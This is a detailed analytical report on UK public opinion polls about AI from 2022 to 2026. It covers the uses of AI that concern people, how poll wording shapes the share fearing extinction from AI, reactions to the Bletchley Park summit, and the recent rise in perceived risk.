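For the six repeated uses, people saw about as much benefit in 2024 as in 2022, but they were more concerned. All six net scores fell:

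| Use | Net score, 2022 | Net score, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer detection | 1.58 | 1.34 |
| Facial recognition in policing | 1.23 | 1.17 |
| Loan assessment | Positive | Positive, but lower |
| Robotic care assistants | Positive | −0.07 |
| Welfare assessment | 0.04 | Negative |
| Driverless cars | Negative | More negative |

The share of people concerned about AI in welfare assessment rose the most, from 44% to 59%. Perceived benefit and concern need to be looked at separately because both can rise at once. The share calling facial recognition in policing beneficial rose from 86% to 91%, but its net score fell slightly because concern grew too.

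The organisations behind the survey disagree about whether concern over driverless cars has increased. In its press release *7 in 10 say laws and regulations would increase their comfort* (2025), the Ada Lovelace Institute said concern had increased for all six uses. NatCen counted five, leaving out driverless cars. Concern about them rose from 72% to 75%, and the margin of error on that change is about 2.4 points before allowing for weighting, so the rise is borderline and either count is defensible.

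Between 2022 and 2024, the share of people ticking each worry rose by about six points on average, across the closely matching options for the six uses. Concern about privacy grew especially fast. The share worried that police facial recognition would gather personal information that third parties might obtain rose from 38% to 56%, and the share worried that welfare assessment would make personal information less secure rose from 19% to 33%.

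Worry about job cuts rose by 7 to 12 percentage points for each of the five uses where respondents could select it. The government tracker, which used a different panel, also found that more people expected AI to harm job opportunities in 2024 than in 2022. Worry about discrimination hardly changed. In both years, 15% thought facial recognition would be more likely than the police to discriminate.

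The change of method may explain some of these increases. The share ticking each benefit also rose, by about three points on average, although people's overall ratings of benefit were fairly stable, so respondents in 2024 may have been more willing to tick boxes. Worries rose more than that, which suggests that concern also grew. The Ada Lovelace Institute warned that the samples differed and that comparisons between them were "indicative of trends, and not conclusive evidence".

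### Experience of AI-related harms

The 2024 survey also asked people how often they had come across four kinds of online harm that AI might have generated. Two-thirds (67%) had encountered at least one a few times or more, and 39% had encountered at least one many times. The most common was false information (61%), followed by financial fraud or scams (58%), deepfake images or videos (58%), and content promoting violence, abuse or hate (39%).

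The institute's press release called these figures exposure to "harms from AI", which overstates the evidence. People can't always tell whether AI produced a scam email or a false story, and for each type of harm, at least 20% were unsure. The figures also count encounters rather than damage, so someone who recognised a deepfake and scrolled past it would count the same as someone it deceived. They are better evidence of how often people believe they encounter such material than of how much harm AI has done.

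Young adults reported the most exposure. Among those aged 18 to 24, 85% had encountered deepfakes and 81% false information, though that group had only 73 people, so the margin of error on each figure is at least eight points. Among people aged 65 to 74, 57% had encountered fraud and 53% false information. Overall, 94% of the public were very or somewhat concerned about the spread of harmful AI-generated content.

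### From 62% to 72%

The surveys' best-known result comes from asking which of several measures, if any, would make people more comfortable with the use of AI. "Laws and regulations" was the most popular answer both times, chosen by 62% in 2022 and 72% in 2024.

The full option was for laws that would prohibit certain uses of technology and guide the use of all AI. In 2022 it was one of seven measures. In 2024 there were eight, because the researchers had divided the option on explanations into two: how AI systems work in general, and how a system reached a decision about the respondent. Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025), in *BSA 42*, an analysis of the 2024 data, list the others as:

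- more human involvement and control
- a way to appeal to a human specialist
- assurance that a government regulator had found the AI acceptable
- protection of personal information
- regular checks for discrimination

People could choose as many as they liked, and support for laws was high on both the political left and right.

NatCen summarised the result as 72% supporting laws on AI, but the question asked what would make people more comfortable with AI. Some people might support a law and still not tick the box, either because they were already at ease with AI or because they wanted it banned and would never be comfortable with it. As with DSIT's later questions on legislation, respondents did not have to weigh laws against any drawbacks.

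On a separate question in 2024, 88% of respondents thought it important for the government or regulators, and not just private companies, to have the power to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm. The survey had no equivalent question in 2022.

Sampling error cannot explain the ten-point rise on the comfort question. The margin of error on the change is about two points, or about three with a generous allowance for weighting. Adding Northern Ireland to the sample cannot explain the rise either, because so few of the UK's people live there.

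Other changes are harder to rule out. The two surveys used different panels and asked about different uses of AI before the question on laws. In 2022 everyone was asked about unlocking a phone, and about half were asked about a robotic vacuum cleaner. The 2024 list had nothing so mild, which may have made people more likely to favour laws, although the 2022 list did include autonomous weapons and political advertising.

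The increase for laws may also be partly due to people ticking boxes more readily in 2024. The share choosing a right of appeal rose too, from 59% to 65%. If this readiness explained all of the average three-point rise across the benefits, a similar effect would account for about a third of the increase for laws.

A question that allowed only one answer suggests that much of the rise in support for laws was real. The researchers asked people to weigh the accuracy of AI decisions against the ability to explain them. In 2022, 53% chose one of the two strictest positions, that an explanation should always accompany a decision or that humans should always make the decisions and be able to explain them. In 2024, 62% did. The Ada Lovelace Institute described these preferences as little changed, but the nine-point increase is almost as large as the one for laws, and it cannot be the result of people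 ticking more boxes. The change of panel might have affected both results, however.

The 62% baseline comes from interviews held in late 2022, although the institute's press release dated it to 2023, the year of publication. The rise therefore covers the two years in which chatbots became widely known, and the surveys cannot show when in that period opinion changed.

### No third survey yet

The institutes do not appear to have published a third survey by early December 2026. In 2025, the Ada Lovelace Institute ran a separate poll on how regulation should work. In September 2026, *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), a study of public use and attitudes, still cited the 2024 survey for figures on LLMs. The scores for all eight uses are thus two years old and predate the spread of AI agents that can send emails and make purchases for their users.

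## How many Britons think AI could threaten human survival?

Polls have put the figure from 9% to 75%, mainly because they asked different questions. In December 2025, 75% of adults told YouGov they were concerned that AI could eventually pose a threat to humanity. *British public perception of existential risks* (Elsey and Moss, 2024) asked people in the summer of 2024 to list likely causes of human extinction in their own words, and about 9% mentioned AI.

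Two other surveys gave results in between. YouGov (2023) found that 17% picked AI from a list as one of the most likely causes of extinction. A survey by the research company Public First for the Center for Data Innovation (2024) found that 24% saw a greater than 10% chance of a superintelligence causing human extinction within 100 years. A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual tasks.

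| Survey | Date | Sample | What people had to do | Result for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 31 May to 1 June 2023 | 2,076 adults, Great Britain | Choose up to three likely causes of extinction from a list | 17% |
| YouGov | 31 May to 1 June 2023 | 2,076 adults, Great Britain | Say whether the government should make contingency plans for each threat | 64% |
| Center for Data Innovation | Published July 2024 | Over 2,000 adults, UK | Judge the chance of extinction within 100 years | 24% said over 10% |
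| Elsey and Moss | 31 July to 2 August 2024 | 1,452 adults, Great Britain | List three likely causes of extinction, with no prompt | 9% |
| YouGov | 4 December 2025 | 1,287 adults, UK | Say how concerned they were about a threat to humanity | 75% concerned, 29% very |

Only the last result is recent. The others are history, from before AI agents came into wide use.

### Picking from a list

YouGov first asked its list question in 2016. Respondents see about ten threats, from nuclear war to an alien invasion, and choose up to three that they think are most likely to cause human extinction. One option is "Robots / artificial intelligence".

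| Threat chosen | 2016 | January 2022 | After the invasion of Ukraine, 2022 | May to June 2023 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 38% | 43% | 61% | 55% | About two-thirds |
| Climate change | 31% | 42% | 41% | 38% | – |
| Pandemic | 27% | 30% | – | 29% | – |
| Meteor or asteroid | 26% | 25% | – | 20% | – |
| Robots or AI | 5% | 7% | 7% | 17% | – |

A dash means the published accounts of that wave give no figure. Nuclear war led in 2016, according to YouGov's *Nearly four in ten people think that nuclear weapons are the most likely cause*, and has stayed ahead since. Even in 2023, people chose nuclear war more than three times as often as AI, and climate change more than twice as often.

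Before ChatGPT, few Britons chose AI as a cause of human extinction. In January 2022, YouGov surveyed 1,747 adults in Great Britain (*Survey Results*, 2022). Only 7% chose AI from a list of possible causes, the same share as chose a solar flare, while 16% chose the bees dying out. AI's share was this low even though YouGov had just mentioned it to respondents. The previous question asked whether extinction was more likely to come from technology or the environment, and gave AI and nuclear weapons as examples of technology.

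These figures do not show how many people expect AI to wipe out humanity, because the question asks which causes of extinction are most likely. People can answer it even if they think extinction from any cause is very unlikely. In January 2022, 79% thought an extinction event was unlikely in their lifetime and 23% thought humans would never die out, yet only 14% answered "don't know" when they saw the list of causes.

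In both 2022 and 2023, between 9% and 11% of respondents thought an extinction event was likely in their lifetime. That group should include anyone who expected AI to end humanity in that time, so at most about one person in ten expected this. The true share was probably much lower, since most people thought other causes more likely.

### The jump in 2023

The share choosing AI rose ten points, from 7% in early 2022 to 17% in 2023. With samples of this size, the margin of error on the change is about two points, so the rise is much too large to be due to chance. AI was the only threat on the list whose share rose in that period.

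The interviews took place on 31 May and 1 June 2023, according to a catalogue entry for the poll, *Likelihood of various human extinction events and the need for government contingency plans* (Field, 2023). The timing matters because on 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, had published a widely reported statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of several leading AI companies had signed it.

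That week's headlines probably account for some of the rise. But ChatGPT had come out six months earlier, and the series has no reading between early 2022 and the end of May 2023, so there is no way to tell how much of the rise came before the statement.

News can change people's answers within weeks, and the change can last, as it did for nuclear war. After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, YouGov repeated the question and found that the share choosing nuclear war had risen from 43% to 61%, while the other answers had barely moved. The figure was still 55% in 2023 and about two-thirds in January 2025, according to Shawcroft's article for the London branch of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, *UK Public Opinion says Nuclear War is Biggest Threat of Extinction*.

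It is less clear whether the rise for AI lasted. YouGov interviewed 2,225 adults for the January 2025 survey (Field, 2025, *Likelihood of various human extinction events*). Shawcroft, writing about nuclear weapons, gave no figure for AI.

YouGov also asked whether the government should be developing realistic contingency plans for each threat. The share who wanted plans for robots and AI rose from 27% in 2016 to 43% in January 2022 and 64% in 2023. YouGov noted that the 16-point rise between 2016 and 2022 was the largest for any threat. It came before ChatGPT and the Center for AI Safety's statement, and well before many people ranked AI among the likeliest causes of extinction.

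### Naming AI without a prompt

Elsey and Moss, of the research organisation Rethink Priorities, asked people to name the things they thought most likely to wipe out humanity within a century. They provided three blank spaces instead of a list, because a list can suggest answers. They recruited the respondents through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, and weighted the results by age, ethnicity, gender, region, education and vote at the 2024 election. A language model sorted the answers into categories, and the researchers checked its work by hand.

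| Cause named without a prompt, 2024 | Share of adults |
|---|---|
| Climate change | 58% |
| Nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction | 42% |
| Pandemics | 37% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% |
| Natural disasters | 10% |
| AI | 9% |

The AI figure has a margin of error of about 1.5 points before allowing for weighting. The AI category included robots but not general complaints about technology, which the researchers counted separately. They also separated nuclear weapons from war in general. Altogether, 75% of people mentioned war or weapons of mass destruction.

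Elsey and Moss's 9% is lower than YouGov's 17% even though people in their survey gave more answers. About 90% of them filled in all three spaces, while YouGov's respondents chose an average of about two threats each. More answers per person should have raised every percentage, as seems to have happened with climate change (58%, compared with YouGov's 38%).

Elsey and Moss suggested two explanations, both of which they called speculative. Some people may never have thought of AI as a cause of extinction but find the idea plausible when they see it on a list. Others may have thought of it but left it out for fear of looking silly, and seeing it on a pollster's list reassures them that it is an acceptable answer. Timing may also explain part of the gap, since YouGov interviewed people in the week of the extinction statement and Elsey and Moss did so 14 months later.

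### Probability, timing and loss of control

The Public First survey is one of the few in Britain to ask how likely AI is to cause human extinction. Its sponsor, the Center for Data Innovation, is a think tank that usually argues against heavy regulation of technology, so it had no obvious interest in making AI look dangerous. The Center is part of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), whose press release, *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI* (2024), led with hopeful findings and reported that people's most common feeling about AI was curiosity.

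While 24% saw a greater than 10% chance of a superintelligence causing extinction within 100 years, 34% said the same of climate change and 14% of an asteroid. The asteroid figure suggests that people were not using probabilities carefully. Impacts as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs happen roughly once in 100 million years, so the chance of one in any century is about one in a million. How people ranked the threats is therefore more informative than the percentages.

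AI ranked above asteroids on Public First's question, but below them on YouGov's list and in the unprompted survey. Public First asked specifically about a superintelligence, in a questionnaire that also covered the dangers such a system might bring. That probably made it easier for respondents to imagine AI causing extinction than seeing the words "robots" and "artificial intelligence" on a list did.

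People saw superintelligence as more than science fiction. Nearly half (47%) expected AI to reach human level by the end of the 2030s, and 20% thought it already had. Few specialists in mid-2024 would have agreed with that 20%, so some respondents must have had a looser idea of human-level AI. About half thought an AI would have to feel emotions to be as smart as a human.

In the Public First survey, 70% thought people would use a superintelligence to create new weapons, and 38% thought the superintelligence itself would actively seek to destroy human civilisation. The second figure is close to the 34% who chose humans losing control over AI in the government's 2023 tracker, although the tracker asked people to pick the greatest risks and Public First asked what they thought would happen.

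YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* described a series of public warnings about the technology in September 2026. On 10 September, YouGov's daily question, *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human life...* (2026), asked whether that prospect was realistic or unrealistic. This was more direct than asking people to rank AI against other things or say how worried they were, but it didn't define how likely something must be to count as realistic. Someone who puts the chance at 2% could call it realistic because 2% is a lot when everyone's life is at stake, or unrealistic because it almost certainly won't happen.

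### Why 9% and 75% can both be right

To name AI without a prompt, people have to think of it themselves and rank it above nearly everything else that might end humanity. If they are given a list, they don't have to think of it, but they still have to choose it over most of the other threats. A question about concern doesn't make them choose, because someone can be concerned about AI, nuclear war, climate change and several other dangers at once.

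YouGov's 2023 survey shows how much this matters, because the same people answered both the question with a limit of three choices and the question with no limit:

| Threat, 2023 | Among the most likely causes of extinction | Government should make contingency plans |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 55% | 88% |
| Climate change | 38% | 82% |
| Pandemic | 29% | 87% |
| Meteor or asteroid | 20% | 62% |
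| Robots or AI | 17% | 64% |

Nearly four times as many people wanted plans for AI as ranked it among the most likely causes of extinction. These answers are consistent, since people can want plans for a disaster they don't expect. The gap was even wider for pandemics (58 points, compared with 47 for AI). On both questions, AI came well behind nuclear war, climate change and pandemics, and about level with asteroids.

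The poll results could fit together as follows in a hypothetical group of 100 people. Nine name AI without being prompted, and another eight choose it from a list. A further 12 are very concerned about AI but think other threats are more likely to cause extinction, and 46 are somewhat concerned. The remaining 25 are unconcerned or unsure. That makes 9% on the unprompted question, 17% on the list, 29% "very concerned" and 75% concerned overall. Real opinion is less tidy, and the polls are from different years. Some people might choose AI from the list without worrying about it, because they think extinction is remote.

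The word "concerned" is also ambiguous. A commenter on the online post *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it* criticised an American YouGov question on AI and the end of the human race because respondents could be saying how worried they are, given how likely they think the outcome is, or how bad it would be if it happened. Almost everyone would be concerned about human extinction in the second sense.

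British data suggest that people distinguish between how much an AI risk worries them and how likely they think it is. For *UK Compass*, a study of public attitudes to AI by Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights, YouGov surveyed UK adults about a range of possible AI outcomes in December 2025 (effective sample 2,774). People were worried about losing their privacy and about AI replacing low-paid jobs, and they expected both to happen. They were also worried about biological weapons and about AI and the control of nuclear weapons, but thought these less likely. A poll that asked only about concern would have shown little difference between the two kinds of risk.

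YouGov's December 2025 question also mentioned a threat to humanity, not extinction, so some of the 75% may have been thinking of mass unemployment, wars fought with AI or people forgetting how to think for themselves.

Polls on climate change show a similar gap between question wordings. The Washington Examiner's *Majority of British adults convinced climate change could lead to human extinction* reported a 2019 ComRes poll with that finding. From YouGov's list, only 31% chose climate change in 2016 and 42% in January 2022. More people agree that a threat could cause human extinction than rank it among the likeliest causes.

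### Shallow answers or real unease?

These polls may mostly record quick reactions to a frightening sentence, and there is a good deal of evidence for this view. In *UK Compass*, a majority expressed at least some concern about each of the 14 AI risks listed, so majority concern about a threat to humanity is roughly what this kind of question produces. People also endorse some very unlikely things in surveys. In January 2022, 15% wanted the government to make contingency plans for an alien invasion.

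Even in the week of the Bletchley Park summit, only 18% of Britons said their first thought about AI was of risks to humanity's survival, according to YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*. People expect more ordinary harms in their own lives. In June 2026 the Office for National Statistics (ONS, 2026) found that 81% thought AI could make it hard to tell whether news was fake, 77% mentioned the use of personal data without consent and 63% mentioned a greater chance of cybercrime.

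The opposite view is that people are genuinely uneasy about where AI is heading, even if few have a clear idea of how it might kill them. The best evidence comes from questions that made it easy to give a favourable answer about AI. Public First asked whether trying to create a superintelligence was a good or bad idea, and 51% said bad while 21% said good. In April 2026, King's College London asked 2,000 people aged 16 and over whether they agreed with a series of statements about AI. Only 24% agreed that AI was positive for humanity, even though people tend to agree with survey statements. 41% said they were afraid of AI, and 48% would rather avoid AI-based technologies.

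Between a quarter and a third of people answered "don't know" to each of the King's College statements. But reluctance to hand control to AI extends well beyond the minority who name it as a cause of human extinction. In a companion YouGov poll of 1,187 adults on 8 December 2025, 72% said they would never trust AI to act on their behalf without their approval for each action, and 62% said they would never trust it to operate a vehicle without human oversight. People could give those answers for reasons unrelated to extinction, such as a fear of expensive mistakes.

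Both views have some truth in them. Most of the 75% who said they were concerned (45% of all adults) chose "somewhat concerned", an easy answer for someone who has heard the warnings and has not thought much about them. The 29% who said they were very concerned are harder to dismiss as polite or unsure, and they outnumbered the 20% who were not very or not at all concerned.

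## What did the public make of the 2023 Bletchley Park summit?

In a poll published in the week of the summit, 76% of people thought it was important for the UK to host it. But few pollsters asked about the event itself, and no published survey seems to have measured how many people had heard of it or what the public thought in the weeks just after.

### Who came and why Sunak stressed extreme risks

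According to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023), about 150 people attended, including ministers, company leaders, academics and representatives of civil society. China took part on the first day and agreed to the declaration. On the second day, a smaller group met to agree the voluntary plan for testing models. The government's *Safety Testing* (2023) does not list China in this group.

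In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), the countries addressed more than catastrophic risks. They called bias, privacy and deceptive content "critically important" issues, and also singled out frontier AI as a particular danger, especially in cybersecurity and biotechnology.

Rishi Sunak had explained the emphasis on extreme risks a week earlier in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023). He warned that AI could help terrorists build chemical or biological weapons and that, in the most unlikely cases, humanity could lose control of it completely. He told people not to lose sleep over this, but argued that governments had to take the risk seriously because the consequences would be so grave and because many of the developers were themselves giving the warning. Only the companies themselves were testing their models, and in his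 view only governments could properly judge the threat to national security. He still rejected any rush to regulate, asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand.

### Support for hosting it

The 76% comes from a Savanta poll of 2,060 UK adults for the political news site PoliticsHome, apparently the only published poll that named the summit. PoliticsHome's *Public Supports AI Safety Summit* reported that 15% thought hosting the summit was unimportant. Some Conservative MPs had objected to China's invitation, but 73% of the public thought it important that China attend, and 78% thought the same of the United States.

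However, people very readily answered "important". Even Brazil, the lowest of the seven countries listed, scored 63%. Savanta's respondents were also more hopeful about AI than those in other surveys that autumn. In Savanta's poll, 39% expected AI to have a positive effect on British society and the economy and 24% expected a negative one, while YouGov found 16% optimistic about AI's impact and 35% pessimistic. Savanta's sample or questionnaire may therefore have produced unusually favourable answers about the summit too.

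In Savanta's poll, 46% of respondents wanted the government to focus equally on AI's opportunities and risks, 25% wanted more focus on opportunities and 18% wanted more on risks. Fewer than one in five therefore shared Sunak's emphasis on risks at the summit, although an equal focus is an easy answer for anyone without a strong view.

Other surveys asked about things the summit was meant to deliver, without mentioning the summit itself. The government commissioned one from Deltapoll, which interviewed 1,090 UK adults between 9 and 13 October as part of a nine-country study. The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation's *International survey of public opinion on AI safety* reported that 76% of people in the UK agreed that independent experts should test powerful AI to make sure it is safe. No country had a higher figure, and Japan had the lowest, at 59%. In the UK, 62% supported a government-backed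 institute to do the testing. The results came out on 27 October, the day after Sunak announced such an institute.

Ipsos' *Public attitudes to AI* (2023) also found that 64% thought governments working together were doing too little to regulate AI, while 9% thought they were doing the right amount and 3% too much. Ipsos surveyed 5,098 people aged 16 and over from a panel it had recruited at random, so its sample is the strongest of the three. But the question was about regulation, and the summit produced a declaration and a voluntary testing plan, so the answers don't directly measure opinion of the summit.

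### First thoughts about AI

YouGov asked people what they thought of first when AI came up. Half said its effects on everyday life, such as jobs and society, and 18% said the risks to humanity's survival. The figures had hardly changed since May, when YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) reported 52% and 17%. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

YouGov published the October figures in the week of the summit but probably collected them earlier. The same article reported low confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, and YouGov's *How much confidence do you have, if any* (2023) shows that 2,805 adults in Great Britain answered that question on 26 October. If YouGov asked both questions together, people answered them on the day of Sunak's speech, six days before the summit began.

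People's first thoughts about AI don't necessarily show what they believe about it. They may think first of killer robots but consider them fiction, or think first of jobs and still believe that AI could destroy humanity. When Ipsos asked about belief directly in September, 19% thought AI likely to lead to human extinction and 54% thought it unlikely. The 19% is close to YouGov's 18%, but neither survey shows that the two groups were the same kind of people.

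### Did the agenda ignore present harms?

Two days before the summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals sent Sunak an open letter calling it a "missed opportunity". The letter was coordinated by the Trades Union Congress (TUC), the digital rights campaigners Open Rights Group, and Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI. According to *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (Cantwell-Corn, 2023), the signatories objected that the summit concentrated on remote risks from frontier AI while people were already losing jobs because of algorithmic decisions, facing unfair profiling for loans and living under biometric surveillance. They also complained that the summit included the companies building the systems but left out the workers and communities most affected.

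The letter was a judgement on the plans for the summit, not its outcome. The government had consulted some civil society groups beforehand, and in *AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023), a summary of that work, it thanked them for helping to shape the discussions. The guest list included 46 academic and civil society organisations and 40 from the technology industry. At the summit, participants called for action on current harms with the same urgency as on frontier risks, according to the UK government's summary. So the summit did not ignore current harms, but its objectives were about frontier AI, and the number of guests from each sector is little evidence of who set those objectives.

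The public largely agreed with the unions about jobs. Half of YouGov's respondents thought first of everyday effects, and 70% of Savanta's were worried about AI's impact on employment, while 73% were worried about crime and online safety. When the Office for National Statistics (2023) asked how AI might harm people's own lives, 72% chose the use of their data without consent, 68% difficulty in telling whether news was fake and 60% a greater chance of cybercrime. The wording made everyday answers more likely, because few people would describe human extinction as a negative impact on their own life.

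The DSIT tracker of August 2023 is a fairer test because it put both kinds of harm on one list. Job losses came first, but bias, which was central to the letter, came well behind humans losing control over AI. In a YouGov poll for ControlAI in October, 60% wanted public policy to prevent superintelligent AI from emerging, according to ControlAI's *Poll Reveals British Voters Overwhelmingly Favour Regulation*. Many people who thought first about jobs must also have wanted something done about the extreme risks.

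The public also disagreed with the signatories about surveillance. In Deltapoll's nine-country survey, people named diagnosing illness and detecting crime from surveillance footage as the two most useful applications of AI. Public opinion was closer to the letter on loans. Ipsos found that 48% were uncomfortable with AI deciding whether to lend someone money, while 26% were comfortable.

55% of Savanta's respondents thought large technology companies had too much influence over AI policy. Only 26% thought charities and civil society groups had too little, and 19% thought they had too much. Most respondents therefore shared the signatories' complaint about the companies, but far fewer agreed that groups like the signatories' own deserved a bigger role.

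### The People's Panel on AI

Connected by Data also ran the People's Panel on AI, an experiment that gave a few members of the public time to think about AI. They followed the AI Fringe, a week of talks and debates held in London and elsewhere alongside the summit, as well as reports from the summit itself.

The Sortition Foundation, which selects people for such panels by lottery, chose the members. Davies (2023) explained in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 1* that the foundation wrote to people on an opt-in list and more than 490 expressed interest. It then drew 12 at random, balancing the group by sex, age, ethnicity, place and experience of AI. They were aged 22 to 70 and all lived in England. Eleven took part in the final panel.

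The panel's members first met on Zoom on 25 October. Their one-word descriptions of how they felt about AI included "curious", "frightened", "potential" and "nervous". The next week they spent four days in London, where they tried generative AI tools, attended Fringe sessions and questioned experts. On 2 November, according to Connected by Data's *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 4* (2023), they heard a session on the future of work and watched recordings of the summit's working groups reporting their conclusions. They also discussed AI governance with a DSIT official and three outside specialists.

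The next day they presented seven recommendations, which Davies (2023), in *People's Panel on AI Bulletin 5*, lists:

- a global governing body for AI, including citizens and countries of the global south
- a UK system of governance with citizens at the heart of decisions
- efforts to raise awareness of AI in schools, homes and workplaces
- training to help workers through the transition, perhaps with a tax on employers
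- a continuing national conversation, with the panel kept in being
- a shared vision of AI that serves human needs
- transparency, for example through records like an aircraft's black box that investigators could open when something went wrong

The members said they had wanted to hear more about both present and extreme risks, including the current harms of social media, the climate and the power of technologists, and practical safeguards against AI as a possible weapon of mass destruction. According to the AI Fringe's own report on the week, they called for binding law with consequences for companies that broke it, and asked why the UK was not following the European Union in that direction. Days earlier, Sunak had ruled out hurrying to legislate.

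A facilitator thought several members left with fewer fears and more confidence that they could challenge bad uses of AI. Connected by Data (2024), which organised the panel, argued that it had proved the public could understand AI quickly and at little cost. The panel did show that people with no background in the subject could produce sensible proposals within a week. But people who join a list for such events and then give up four days are more interested in public affairs than most, and a group of 11 cannot be used to estimate what share of the country would agree with them.

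The programme may also have influenced members' views. Its organisers had coordinated the open letter against the summit's agenda, and the Fringe was meant to cover AI's current effects on society. Members spent most of the week hearing about jobs, democracy and everyday uses of AI. Their emphasis on those subjects, and on giving citizens a larger role, was partly to be expected. Their interest in weapons and a global regulator is better evidence of their own views, because the programme did less to encourage it.

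### Why the polls cannot show an effect

A cluster of surveys came out around the summit, which makes it easy to mistake them for the public's reaction to it. The interviews came earlier:

| Survey | Interviews | Published |
|---|---|---|
| Office for National Statistics | 26 July to 1 October 2023 | 30 October |
| Ipsos | 14 to 20 September | November |
| Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation | 9 to 13 October | 27 October |
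| YouGov, first thoughts | Probably 26 October | Summit week |
| Savanta for PoliticsHome | No dates given | Summit week |

To measure the summit's effect on public opinion, a pollster would have had to ask the same question shortly before and shortly after 1 and 2 November. YouGov's two polls come closest, but both were taken before the summit. They show that people's first thoughts about AI barely changed during months of publicity, including publicity about the government's preparations. That is a reason to doubt that two more days of news would have changed them much, though neither poll measured this.

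*Rishi Sunak's AI summit gamble paid off*, from the Institute for Government think tank, was more positive about the summit's reception, judging that Sunak would be happy with a "relatively optimistic public narrative". But a narrative in the press and among policy specialists can improve without the public noticing, and there seems to be no poll from the following weeks to check this judgement against.

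The next wave of the government tracker came in the summer of 2024, at least eight months after the summit and following a change of government. Its figures on job opportunities and healthcare were close to those of August 2023, so a large and lasting change in general attitudes is unlikely. Neither question was about the extreme risks that Sunak had put at the centre of the summit, so opinion on those could have changed without affecting these figures.

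## Has concern grown since 2023?

Concern has grown since 2023. In June 2026, 38% of adults in Great Britain thought AI had more risks than benefits, up from 28% in the summer of 2023. Answers to other survey questions suggest that most of the change came after August 2025. People were no more nervous about AI in 2026 than in mid-2023, but they were much less excited about it.

Two organisations have asked the public the same general questions about AI since 2023. The Office for National Statistics (2026) surveyed 3,510 people aged 16 and over between 3 and 28 June, picking them at random from people who had completed its earlier surveys. Ipsos includes Britain in a regular international online survey of people under 75. Ipsos' *Global Views on A.I. 2023* (2023) gives British figures from late May and early June of that year, and Ipsos' *The British reserve* (2026) gives the latest. King's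 College London's *Over 40% of people are limiting AI use* (2026) compares a poll from October 2023 with one from June 2026.

| Answer | 2023 | 2026 | Change in points | Larger than sampling error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI has more risks than benefits (Office for National Statistics) | 28% | 38% | +10 | Yes |
| Disagree that AI will benefit them (Office for National Statistics) | 19% | 27% | +8 | Yes |
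| Agree that AI will benefit them (Office for National Statistics) | 32% | 36% | +4 | Yes |
| AI products make them nervous (Ipsos) | 65% | 62% | −3 | No |
| AI products make them excited (Ipsos) | 42% | 29% | −13 | Yes |
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks (Ipsos) | 46% | 38% | −8 | Yes |
| Trust AI not to discriminate (Ipsos) | 47% | 38% | −9 | Yes |
| Trust companies using AI to protect their data (Ipsos) | 42% | 37% | −5 | Barely |
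| AI has more risks than benefits (King's College London) | 48% | 52% | +4 | Barely |

The last column assumes that Ipsos interviewed about 1,000 people in Britain each time, its usual number for this survey. That gives a margin of error of about four points on a change. For the Office for National Statistics, the margin is under three points if at least 2,000 people answered in 2023. Weighting would widen all of these margins a little.

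### Fewer people are undecided

The Office for National Statistics asked about the risks and benefits of AI four times, and its bulletins give four figures for whether people thought AI would benefit them. A dash means the bulletins give no figure.

| Answer | July to October 2023 | November 2023 | August 2024 | August 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More risks than benefits | 28% | 26% | 25% | – | 38% |
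| Equal risks and benefits | 43% | – | – | – | 43% |
| More benefits than risks | 14% | – | – | – | 13% |
| Don't know | 16% | 12% | 10% | – | 5% |
| Agree AI will benefit them | 32% | 38% | – | 41% | 36% |
| Neither agree nor disagree | 49% | 47% | – | 39% | 37% |
| Disagree AI will benefit them | 19% | 14% | – | 20% | 27% |

Between the summer of 2023 and June 2026, the share of people who saw more risks than benefits in AI rose by ten percentage points, and the share answering "don't know" fell by eleven. The shares giving the other two answers hardly changed. This would fit with most of the people who had no view in 2023 having since decided that AI was more risky than beneficial, but different people answered each time, so individuals may have changed their minds in many different ways.

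By August 2024, "don't know" had fallen by six points but the share seeing more risks than benefits had not risen, so undecided people seem at first to have moved towards a balanced or favourable view. The share seeing more risks then rose by 13 points. At most five of those points can be a net shift from "don't know". The rest must have come from people who would earlier have said that the risks and benefits were equal, or that the benefits were greater.

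Opinion on whether AI brings personal benefit has become more divided since 2023. The neutral group has shrunk from about half of adults to just over a third, while both agreement and disagreement have grown.

The Office for National Statistics reports that disagreement has nearly doubled since November 2023, from 14% to 27%, a rise of 13 points. But when it asked the same question in summer 2023, 19% disagreed, so the rise since then is 8 points.

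The two 2023 waves gave respondents different definitions of AI, which may be why the later bulletins leave out the first one. The summer definition included self-driving vehicles, which the November one replaced with virtual assistants such as Alexa and facial recognition for unlocking phones. These examples are tamer, and people were slightly more favourable to AI in November. The waves are still of some interest because they fell on either side of the Bletchley Park summit, and they show no sign that a month of publicity about extreme risks turned people against AI in general.

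Self-driving vehicles returned to the list in late 2024 and were still there in June 2026. Their return could explain part of the rise in "more risks" since August 2024 by reminding people of a use of AI that many dislike. The effect is probably small, because 28% saw more risks in the summer of 2023, when self-driving vehicles were on the list, and 26% did in November, when they were not. The share of people who disagreed that AI would benefit them also rose by seven points between August 2025 and June 2026, with a margin of error of about two points, even though the definition was identical in both waves.

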